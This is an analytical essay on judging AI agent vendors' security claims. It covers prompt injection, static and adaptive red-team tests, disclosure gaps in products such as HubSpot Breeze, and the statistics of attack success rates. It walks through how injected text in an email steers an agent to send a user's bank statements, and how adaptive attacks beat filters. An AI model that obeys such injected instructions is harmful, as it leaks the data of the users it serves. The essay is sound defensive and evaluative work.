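# The credibility of AI product security claims made before adversarial testing

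## Agent products, the attacks they face, and what counts as a test

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions for a user through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Companies that sell agents often claim that their products resist attack, and some do so before anyone has seriously tried to break them. A buyer's trust in such a claim should depend mostly on what kind of test, if any, supports it. These claims are harder to judge for agents than for other software because the main attack specific to agents works through ordinary text.

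### What an agent product consists of

OpenAI's Dots, released in September 2026, are a current example. They can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. The underlying language model, GPT-6 Astra, predates the product, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes what the company built around the model, including connections to the user's apps, rules the user can set, and a separate check before a dot acts.

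Other agents have much the same parts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists them in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The model runs inside a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, keeps its memory and carries out the actions it requests. The harness calls tools, and permissions determine which files, accounts and addresses those tools can reach. Vendors add safeguards, such as classifiers that screen inputs or actions.

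A vendor can test the model thoroughly and still learn little about the product. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an attack that does limited harm in a tightly confined agent could expose private data in one with broad access to files and stored passwords. A claim that a product resists attack therefore needs different evidence from a claim that its model does.

### How a message takes over an agent

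Suppose a user asks an email assistant to answer the messages that arrived overnight. One message, from a stranger, looks like a routine note about office paperwork, but one passage asks any assistant reading it for the user's bank statements. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses nearly the same case.

The harness fetches the inbox and places the messages in the model's input, next to the user's request. It then interprets some of the model's output as commands. The stranger's passage may steer the model into producing commands to search for bank statements and then send a reply with the results attached. If so, the harness will carry out both, because the user gave the assistant permission to search and to send. The attack doesn't require a stolen password or a bug in the usual sense.

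Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. It works on real products. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that succeeded half the time in testing with one rather broad user request.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why a model can't simply ignore commands that arrive by email. In SQL injection, an older attack, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw by passing the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation,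 because it takes in one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

Developers label the parts of the stream, with markers for material such as the user's words, the model's own reasoning and text from tools. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Because the wording was the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. The parts written in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every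 word carried the user's label. The style outweighed the developer's labels, and attackers can control the style of the text they inject.

The gardening conversation is a case study on one open model, but Ye and colleagues found similar behavior in others. They also measured 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, which succeeded 2% of the time where the confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

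Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may resist an attack: it detects that the text came from outside, or the text resembles attacks from its training. Both produce the same good score when a vendor tests with known attacks, but only the first should carry over to new ones.

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model break its developer's rules, usually to get harmful information. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A good jailbreak score therefore gives a buyer no evidence that the assistant can resist being hijacked by a stranger's email. People often confuse the two terms, as Willison (2024) complained, and usage is still inconsistent. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, also counts malicious text that users type in themselves as "direct" prompt injection.

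### Kinds of defense

The easiest defense to add is an instruction in the prompt. The developer marks outside content as data, or repeats the user's request after it, to keep the model on its task.

Developers also train models to rank the user's instructions above anything in a web page or an email, often by showing them examples of attacks. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large set of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

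Filters are separate classifiers that inspect the model's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks malicious. OpenAI acknowledges that input filters are weak. It says the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering of people, so catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it.

Vendors can limit what an agent can reach, on the assumption that some attacks will get through. They can confine it to a closed environment, withhold logins it does not need, or make it ask before it sends or buys anything. The Frontier Model Forum recommends thinking in terms of Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The bank statement theft needs all three. An assistant that could write only to approved recipients could not have sent the statements to the attacker. A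 more elaborate design, CaMeL, converts the user's request into a restricted program and tracks where each piece of data came from, to keep outside text from taking over the commands. All of these limits make the agent less useful, and users may click through confirmation requests without reading them.

Limits on what an agent can reach also support a different kind of claim. If the software enforces the configuration, an engineer can inspect it to establish whether the agent can write to a stranger. Only trials can show whether a model will act on a deceptive message, and they measure how often it does.

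### What the attacker knows

No defense stops every attacker, so a security claim needs a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what must be protected. For the email assistant, it might specify that the attacker can send the user mail, can buy a copy of the assistant to practice on, and succeeds if any private message leaves the account.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is mainly about image classifiers, but its reason for insisting on a threat model also applies to agents. Without one, a security claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Carlini and colleagues add that someone who beats a defense with an attack its makers had excluded has learned something useful about the defense but has not broken it. A vendor that publishes no threat model can exploit this by claiming that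 any successful attack fell outside what it meant.

Cryptographers have long assumed by default that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six principles for military ciphers. The second, according to *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Carlini and colleagues add that a legitimate secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. By that standard, the hidden instructions in a mass-market agent are a poor secret, because anyone can open an account and probe the agent.

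Some defenses against prompt injection rely on the attacker not knowing how they work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined one of these, MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a concealed substitute task and looks for actions that occur in both runs. Attacks designed with full knowledge of the method succeeded more often than attacks designed without that knowledge.

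Secrecy still has some value. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, whose remarks appear in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, calls it one more hurdle for the enemy. He recalls that British codebreakers lost time on the German Enigma machine because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors. He advises keeping the secret if desired but never relying on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor may keep the details of its filters private, but a buyer should discount a test in which the attackers did not know those details.

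### Static tests, adaptive tests and the ladder of evidence

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defense being tested. It takes little effort to run and repeat, which makes it useful for comparing versions of a product. An adaptive attack is one revised to beat a particular defense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the attacker build it after the defenders have fully specified their design, knowing that design and restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the design, the attack has to account for the change, so an adaptive test of one release is weak evidence about the security of a later one.

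The two kinds of test can produce very different results for the same system. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, tried both on agents running a Claude model from October 2024. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team, meaning people or programs that try to break a system to find its weaknesses, then wrote new attacks for that model. The best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used while developing it. The model is long obsolete, but the results show that a low attack success rate on a static test can reflect old attacks as much as a strong defense.

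In 2019, Carlini and colleagues judged non-adaptive evaluation to be "of very limited utility", but static testing still became common practice for language models. Nasr and colleagues found that developers were reusing published collections of attacks that had worked on earlier models.

One can arrange the evidence for a security claim as a ladder, from weakest to strongest.

1. No test. The claim rests on the vendor's word or on an argument from design. The argument can be good, if the agent really has no route by which data could leave. For products that claim to "stop" prompt injection outright, David C has one word of advice: beware.

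2. A static test by the vendor. A bad result is informative, since a product that falls to old, public attacks will fall to new ones. A good result shows that the product withstands those particular attacks.

3. An adaptive test by the vendor. For its Atlas browser, OpenAI built an automated attacker that tries an attack in simulation, receives feedback, revises the attack and tries again, as the news site The Decoder describes. OpenAI counts its full access to its own models and its understanding of its own defenses as advantages over outside attackers, and Kerckhoffs would have approved. But the vendor also decides when to stop looking and how much to publish.

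4. An adaptive test by outsiders. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, though some far more often than others. Outsiders have less reason to go easy. They may also know less about the defenses, and a contest scenario can differ from the product on sale.

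5. Long exposure to real attackers, who respect nobody's test plan. This counts only if attackers have been trying. In November 2025 OpenAI had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", so an agent with no known break-ins by that date had proved little. By August 2026 criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents, according to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

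The order is rough, since a vendor that spends months attacking its own product with full knowledge of the design may well find more than an outside firm with a week and a login. No level of testing can prove that a defense works, because trials cannot rule out every successful attack within the threat model. The most an evaluation can do, as Nasr and colleagues put it, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That failure is stronger evidence for the defense when the testers were skilled and well informed.

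The lower rungs still have some value. An untested claim can be true, and every new product starts with untested claims, so a buyer who waited for years of hostile exposure could never buy a new product. Many attackers are also opportunists who reuse attacks that already work, and Nasr and colleagues grant that even filters they could defeat have practical value against such attackers.

Before adversarial testing, true and false security claims look alike to a buyer. A vendor may say that a product resists a particular kind of attacker when its only evidence is an argument from the design or a static test it ran itself. Anyone deciding whether to connect an agent to a company's email has to estimate the probability that such a claim will hold up against capable attackers who know the design and have time and a motive. They usually have to do so before any such attackers have tried.

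## How vendors make security claims and what evidence they publish

One way to judge a vendor's security claim is to ask what a tester would have to find to disprove it. Some common claims are compatible with any number of successful attacks.

### Five kinds of claim

The least a vendor can claim is that testing took place. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) is an attestation for Agentforce, the company's platform for building business agents, with a reporting date in October 2025. It covers the type and scope of the tests but, in Salesforce's words, "does not contain details of vulnerabilities or findings". The attestation would be false if the test never happened or was narrower than described, but it could remain unchanged even if the testers had hijacked an agent on every attempt. Salesforce adds that it tracks and resolves what testers find, and that its SOC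 2 report includes an outside assessment of that process. Buyers learn that the company has a process for handling flaws, but not how many the last test found.

A compliance certificate rests on a real audit, but the audit often doesn't cover how the AI product behaves. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, announced a new SOC 2 Type II report in 2026 on its *Trust Center*, where it posts security documents. In that report, an auditor evaluates the company's controls for security, availability and confidentiality. Refuting the report would require showing that the controls did not work as the auditor described. Such audits mostly concern how a company runs its own systems, so an AI agent that emails a customer list to a stranger might not contradict the report.

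A list of safeguards is more informative. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records the safeguards Anthropic had documented for Claude Code, its coding agent, by the end of 2025. Anthropic trains the model to refuse malicious instructions, runs classifiers over untrusted content, blocks some high-risk websites, and requires confirmation for high-risk actions such as purchases. Claude Code also starts out read-only and needs the user's approval to edit a file or run a command. That default is easy to check, because anyone can install the product and see whether it edits a file without approval. The claim about classifiers is harder to test, because Anthropic promises only that it runs them, not how often they work, so an attack that gets past them wouldn't disprove it.

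Comparative security claims are weaker than they sound. Packetlabs, a security-testing firm that has worked for HubSpot, says HubSpot has "the most extensive cybersecurity measures". Packetlabs doesn't name the other companies or explain how it measures extent, so nobody could disprove the claim. A vendor risks almost as little by calling a release its most secure yet, because its earlier releases may have been poor.

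A vendor's claim to be more secure than its rivals can be tested once it names the rivals and the test, and public contests can supply the test. In a 2025 contest that The Decoder covered, attack success rates ran from 1.5% to 6.7%. Claude models resisted attacks best, including the small and older Claude 3.5 Haiku, and any rival claiming to lead the field would have had to explain that result. A vendor also can't rely on a model's capability as evidence of its security, because NIST found in the contest with 250,000 attempts that more capable models were not consistently better at resisting hijacking. Some attacks beat even the best models in both contests, so a vendor can truthfully call a product "most secure" even if a determined attacker will still break it.

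Few vendors risk publishing a measured attack success rate, which others can check. If someone repeats the test on the same version and gets a much higher rate, the vendor's figure comes into doubt. In 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that the email attack on ChatGPT worked half the time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its published report on that model's testing, includes results on a benchmark of agent attacks from Gray Swan, an outside firm.

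### HubSpot Breeze in five descriptions

Buyers of Breeze, HubSpot's set of agents for marketing, sales and customer service, have good reason to ask about prompt injection. According to *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a profile by Adversa AI, which sells agent security, Breeze has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Its agents read messages from anonymous website visitors, can open customer records, and can send data out through chat replies and connected services. One agent emails sales prospects on its own once an administrator has set it up.

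Buyers can learn very different things about the security of Breeze depending on which document they read. On its marketing page, HubSpot offers "AI you can understand and verify" and describes its systems as independently audited. The text under that heading is about seeing how HubSpot uses a customer's data. HubSpot makes no promise there about resisting attacks, though a reader could easily infer one.

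HubSpot's *Breeze Agents*, a more technical page, covers 14 agents and maps the security controls for each to three published frameworks, one from NIST and two from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software risks. The page lists safeguards but gives no test results. It suggests that HubSpot has gone through the standard risks one by one, which has some value, but a buyer can't tell from it how the agents behave when a visitor types something hostile.

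HubSpot announced in its Trust Center that outside experts had run a 2025 penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in) on its web application, "including the LLMs that power HubSpot's AI features". HubSpot says the resulting attestation describes the scope, the methods, the key findings and what the company did about them. It shares some Trust Center documents only with customers and with people who accept a nondisclosure agreement.

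The tester, Packetlabs, describes a different exercise in its case study. Its testers started from a computer that an attacker is assumed to have taken over, such as an employee's laptop, and saw how far into HubSpot's infrastructure they could get. This is a sensible way to test a company's network, but it doesn't show whether a stranger's message can steer an agent that nobody has broken into.

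Staufer and colleagues chose Breeze as one of three case studies. They found that HubSpot had named Packetlabs as its penetration tester but had provided no method or results, and they called this compliance-focused pattern typical of business platforms. Adversa AI, however, reports in its profile that Packetlabs found low overall risk but also found that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. For the second finding, Adversa AI cites HubSpot's model cards in one place and the Index's own entry on Breeze in another. The two accounts conflict on whether any result is public. Neither includes what the testers tried or how often it worked, which is what a buyer would most want to know.

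HubSpot could have passed its audits, mapped its controls and paid for a serious test, and still be selling agents that a well-written message can hijack. A buyer who reads only the marketing page would probably not suspect that risk.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues studied how much the makers of prominent agents tell the public. They selected 30 agents from 95 candidates: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. Each agent had to work with little supervision, use tools to change things in the world, and be available to the public for general tasks. It also needed wide public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in AI safety commitments.

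The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, from price and legal domicile to defenses and known incidents, for 1,350 entries in all. They used only public information, with a cutoff of December 31, 2025, and did not test any product. Seven of them each filled in the fields they knew best, and another annotator reviewed every entry. They sent the drafts to the companies and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% of the companies replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

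The results for security evidence are poor:

- 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.
- 23 had no information about third-party testing.
- Four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The most autonomous agents did little better. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only those same four had a published safety evaluation of the agent. Perplexity's Comet browser, one of the most autonomous, had none.

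If 23 agents had no third-party testing information, seven should have had some, but Staufer and colleagues describe third-party testing as documented for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. They don't explain the other four, but their annotation rules suggest an answer. Annotators wrote "none found" only when they had found nothing. But work counted as testing of the agent only if it concerned the agent itself, which ruled out general compliance audits and most tests of the underlying model. An agent with partial evidence would therefore be missing from both counts. Breeze probably belongs in this group, because it has a named tester but no results. Claude Code probably does too, because its entry under third-party testing points to the system card of the model it runs on.

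The AI Agent Index found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, but the project's home page shortens this to agents that "have no third-party testing". That goes beyond the evidence, because a company may have commissioned a thorough test and shown it only to customers. HubSpot seems to have done something close to that.

Staufer and colleagues argue that the pattern suggests a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level safety frameworks but choose which hard evidence to release. Leon Staufer, the lead author, said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the language model, while disclosing little about the agent built on it.

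The paper's comparison of nine agents with published capability benchmarks and five with internal safety results is rather weak support. The other 21 agents had no capability benchmarks either, so most of these companies weren't publishing one kind of test while withholding the other. The count of empty fields is better evidence that the companies document their products quite thoroughly except on safety and testing. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety and evaluation, and 135 of their 240 entries (56%) were empty, compared with 92 of 1,110 entries (about 8%) in all the other fields.

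Counts of missing documents can't show whether the companies mean to mislead. The counts also change slightly with rechecking. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge reported 198 empty entries overall and five agents with published security incidents or concerns. The revised paper has 227 and eight. The counts of 25, 23 and four did not change. These figures describe the end of 2025, and some of the companies have surely published more since.

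### The AI Risk Quadrant

In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (June 2026), Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov of Adversa AI rated 100 agents on how exposed they are to attack, how much damage they could do if hijacked, and how good their defenses are. The defense ratings bear most directly on vendors' claims.

Adversa AI splits defense into five parts: filtering inputs, isolating the agent, controlling its actions, checking outputs, and monitoring. Each part can earn up to three points, but the evidence for it limits the score. A defense can earn three points only if outsiders can verify it, for instance by reading its source code or published research that tested it. Technical documentation from the vendor can earn two points, and a defense that an analyst can only infer from the product's design can earn at most one.

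Neelou and colleagues found that 83% of the defense credits they awarded had no public evidence behind them. This is a share of credits, not of agents, and those credits all went to defenses that the raters thought were probably present. A defense that outsiders can't verify may still work well. For example, a vendor could run an excellent sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, and never publish the details. Such isolation matters a great deal for limiting damage, but Neelou and colleagues found it among the least verifiable defenses.

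The remaining 17% includes credits that rest on documented compliance as well as on research and code. But Neelou and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defenses once they excluded monitoring. The share with solid technical evidence is therefore probably below 17%.

Adversa AI sells agent security, so it benefits when buyers believe that agents arrive poorly defended. The raters also worked from documents and published research and did not attack the products, so a vendor with good defenses but thin documentation would score badly. Adversa AI's profile of Breeze gives the overall score as 4.01 in one place and 2.93 in another, and only the first matches the published formula. I would trust the 83% as a rough measure of how little outsiders can check, and put less weight on the scores of individual products.

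The review by Neelou and colleagues also points to ways an accurate list of safeguards can mislead. Among the vendors with the most resources, they repeatedly found guardrails that flag an attack without blocking it, and protections that cost extra or that a single setting turns off.

The product a customer runs may also differ from the one the vendor described. *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Neelou as saying that an agent a buyer has deployed "often has a different security posture than a default platform configuration". Buyers can make an agent more secure by switching on protections that the vendor left off, or less secure by connecting it to all their systems. Security claims should therefore specify the settings they apply to, but most don't.

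### Why vendors publish so little

Buyers can't see how secure an agent is, so they find it hard to reward a vendor for making it secure. Suppose two companies both claim that their assistant has strong protection against prompt injection, but only one spent three months attacking its own product and fixing what it found. If buyers can't tell the two apart, that company has paid for three months of work and gained no sales from it. It would do better to spend the money on things buyers can see, such as new features or a certificate. The Index fits this account. Staufer and colleagues found some compliance standard documented for 25 of the 30 agents, and internal safety results for five.

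Testing also takes time when a company has the least to spare. An adaptive test has to wait until the design is settled, usually shortly before launch, and after a bad result the vendor must either delay or launch with a known weakness. The vendor also has to repeat the test after each big change, and 24 of the 30 agents in the Index came out or received major updates in 2024 and 2025.

Vendors that skipped prompt injection testing have probably faced few consequences so far. As of June 2026, Neelou and colleagues found that confirmed real-world break-ins clustered in connectors, software packages and other components around the agent. Full prompt injection attacks still came mostly from laboratories and red teams.

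A vendor that tests its product and publishes a bad result may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. This can happen even when raters are aware of the problem. In the AI Risk Quadrant, Adversa AI adds points to an agent's exposure score when someone has published an attack on it, and the vendor's own security advisory can count as evidence. If two agents each score 3 out of 4 for exposure to hostile documents, and one has a serious published vulnerability in that area, its factor score rises to 5, which adds 0.56 to its weighted exposure score on a ten-point scale. The other agent stays at 3, though it may have the same flaw and nobody has looked for it.

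Neelou and colleagues advise readers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has examined the product, and note that the agents that look more vulnerable are often just the ones researchers have studied more. Their formula counts exposure in an agent's favor rather than against it once the agent's defenses score above 7 out of 15. But a buyer who skims a ranking or searches for a product's name alongside "vulnerability" will not make these corrections.

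Publishing no results is also the safest choice for a vendor when its competitors publish none. Because 25 of 30 vendors publish no results, a missing result looks normal to buyers, who would wonder what a vendor was hiding if most others published. A vendor that does publish can expect reporters to quote its failure rate without a competitor's figure for comparison.

Responsibility for the security of HubSpot's Breeze is divided. HubSpot builds Breeze on other companies' models, and its customers choose the settings and connected tools. The model's developer can truthfully say that it tested the model, and HubSpot can truthfully say that it tested its application, but neither statement covers the agent a particular customer has assembled. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither the platform nor the customer can see all of the other's part.

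Vendors and testers withhold details for various reasons, some of them good. The most common is that the details would help attackers. Red Hat, describing outside testing that informed the development of Amazon's Nova models, writes that it cannot disclose specific attack vectors "for security reasons", and that the tests showed both strengths and areas for further work. This is a good reason to withhold the attacks themselves, but a poor one to withhold the number of attempts and the share that succeeded, because those figures would help an attacker very little.

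Companies routinely publish far more about ordinary software flaws than about security tests of their AI products. In January 2026, outside researchers told HubSpot about a critical flaw in Jinjava, its open-source tool for generating web pages. HubSpot patched its own systems the next day, then published what the flaw allowed, which versions fixed it, when it finished patching, and the names of the three researchers. Its Trust Center announcement of the test that covered its AI models has no comparable detail.

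Part of the difference is reasonable. Once HubSpot had fixed Jinjava, the description of the flaw was of little use against anyone who had updated. Prompt injection has no such fix, so a published attack may keep working for months, including against other companies' agents. That is a reason to keep the wording of an attack private for longer, but not to leave out the date of the test, the version tested or the number of successes.

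Vendors of business platforms can also argue that any single number would be misleading, because each customer's agent has different tools and permissions. That is true, but a vendor could test two or three typical setups and describe them. Other vendors share results under a nondisclosure agreement. This can work well for a large customer if the report contains real findings and someone on staff can judge them. It doesn't help a small business choosing between two assistants based on their websites, or an outside researcher who wants to check whether the vendor's test was any good.

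## What a security test result can prove

Suppose a vendor reports that attacks on its agent succeeded 2% of the time. How reassuring that figure is depends on what the vendor counted and how many tries the attackers had.

### Two rates from one test

Testers usually build a set of scenarios, each with a task for the agent, a place to plant hostile text, and a harmful action the attacker wants. They attack each scenario many times. The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

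The percentage of attack attempts that succeed can be much lower than the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a public contest with more than 250,000 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest per-attempt success rate of the 13 models, 0.5%, yet contestants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a per-attempt rate of 8.5%, and contestants broke it in all 37. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attacks, even though attackers succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios.

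The per-scenario rate matters more to a determined attacker, who needs only one success. But it rises with the number of attempts, so it means little unless that number is reported. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario.

The success rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all tries but 12.8% of submissions.

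Mixing up such rates can produce a false ranking. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a jailbreak paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one. The older method got one response to each harmful request, while the new one could pick the most promising of 392. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then turned up the randomness of an older Llama model and sent it a set of supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

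### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 2% per attempt, that is 18% over 10 attempts and 87% over 100, and an attacker can send 100 emails at almost no cost.

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose that attacks on two products each succeed in 2% of attempts overall. In the first product, every attempt has a 2% chance of success whatever the scenario, so 100 attempts at each scenario would break about 87% of them. In the second, 2% of scenarios break on every attempt and the rest never do, so 100 attempts at each would still break only 2%.

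Most products fall somewhere in between, and only measurement shows where. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is roughly right, and 99% for a hundred, which is much too pessimistic.

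Attempts can also depend on each other because they reuse the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, though new attempts on those models rarely succeeded. Attackers who see why an attempt failed can also improve the next one, which a formula with a fixed p doesn't account for.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better formula for the success rate of repeated jailbreak attempts. It gives each harmful request its own probability of success and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N tries then shrinks in proportion to N^−α. A small α means that many requests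 are very unlikely to succeed on any one try, so the overall success rate climbs slowly. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

The Opus 4.5 figures allow a similar rough extrapolation. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the unbroken share fell from 66.4% to 37%. If another tenfold increase cut it by the same factor, attackers with 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time. This estimate rests on only two data points, and the attacks are of a different type, so a vendor would do better to measure the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

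Rankings can also change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A comparison of products based on one attempt may likewise rank them in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

### What zero successes means

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p that gives this result a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

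Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 720 attempts, ten at each of 72 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But if an agent that resists a scenario once will nearly always resist it again, the other nine tries add little, and the bound is closer to the 4% that 72 trials would give.

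The effective number of independent trials depends on how similar the outcomes of repeated tries are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tries per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 for independent tries to 1 for identical ones. For 72 scenarios with ten tries each, the effective number is 720 if ρ is 0 and 72 if ρ is 1.

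| Correlation between repeats (ρ) | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Kaur warns that putting a corrected number of trials into the exact formula gives only an approximation. A run with no successes also gives no way to estimate ρ, so testers would have to estimate it from a system against which attacks sometimes succeed, such as the same agent without its safeguards.

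The figures at both ends of the table can be correct, because they measure different things. NIST's *New Report*, on the statistics of AI evaluation, separates performance on a fixed set of test items from performance across the wider population of similar items. All 720 attempts count toward an estimate of the agent's average behavior on those 72 scenarios. A buyer usually wants to know about similar scenarios that nobody tested, and for that purpose 4% is the cautious figure. Adding scenarios would lower it much more reliably than adding repeats.

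Small tests give much higher upper bounds. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on combining defenses, reports an upper bound of 8.8% for a result of zero in 40 runs, using a slightly more cautious method than the formula above, which gives 7.2%. A rate of one in 12 is therefore still plausible, though few readers who saw only "0%" would guess so.

A clean result can still be strong evidence if failures would otherwise be common. Kaur compares the hypotheses that a model fails on 1% of prompts and that it fails on 0.5%. A run of 520 independent prompts with no failures shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 toward the lower rate. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run barely shifts the odds, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

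None of these bounds covers attacks unlike those in the test. For example, a test that uses only emails from strangers does not bound how often a malicious calendar entry will work. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, an attack in a constrained coding environment failed on all 200 attempts. A graphical interface is a different surface, meaning a different route by which hostile content reaches an agent. Without safeguards, attackers who could place content there succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

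A test result also depends on the attackers' skill. Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent, the bound on the success rate would be 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who took part. Willison was impressed by the progress in training models to resist injection, but advised against deploying an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

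Even an attacker that adapts to its target can miss a weakness. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker could have used the same technique but did not use it as effectively.

### How far a passed test should move a buyer

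Bayes' rule determines how much a test result should change confidence that a defense is robust. It requires three estimates: how common robust defenses are, how often robust defenses pass the test, and how often fragile ones pass it. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values for agent products.

Suppose that 20 of 100 defenses are robust and 80 are fragile, and that 95% of the robust ones and 90% of the fragile ones pass a static test. Then 19 robust and 72 fragile defenses pass. For a buyer who knows only that a product passed, the chance that it is robust is 19 in 91, or about 21%, up from 20% before the test.

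Now suppose an adaptive test passes 90% of the robust defenses and 10% of the fragile ones. Then 18 robust and 8 fragile defenses pass, so the chance that a passing defense is robust rises to 69%. The adaptive test fails slightly more robust defenses, but it is far more informative because it fails most of the fragile ones.

Failing the static test lowers the chance that a defense is robust from 20% to 11%, because one of the nine defenses that fail it is robust. Failing the adaptive test lowers the chance to about 3%.

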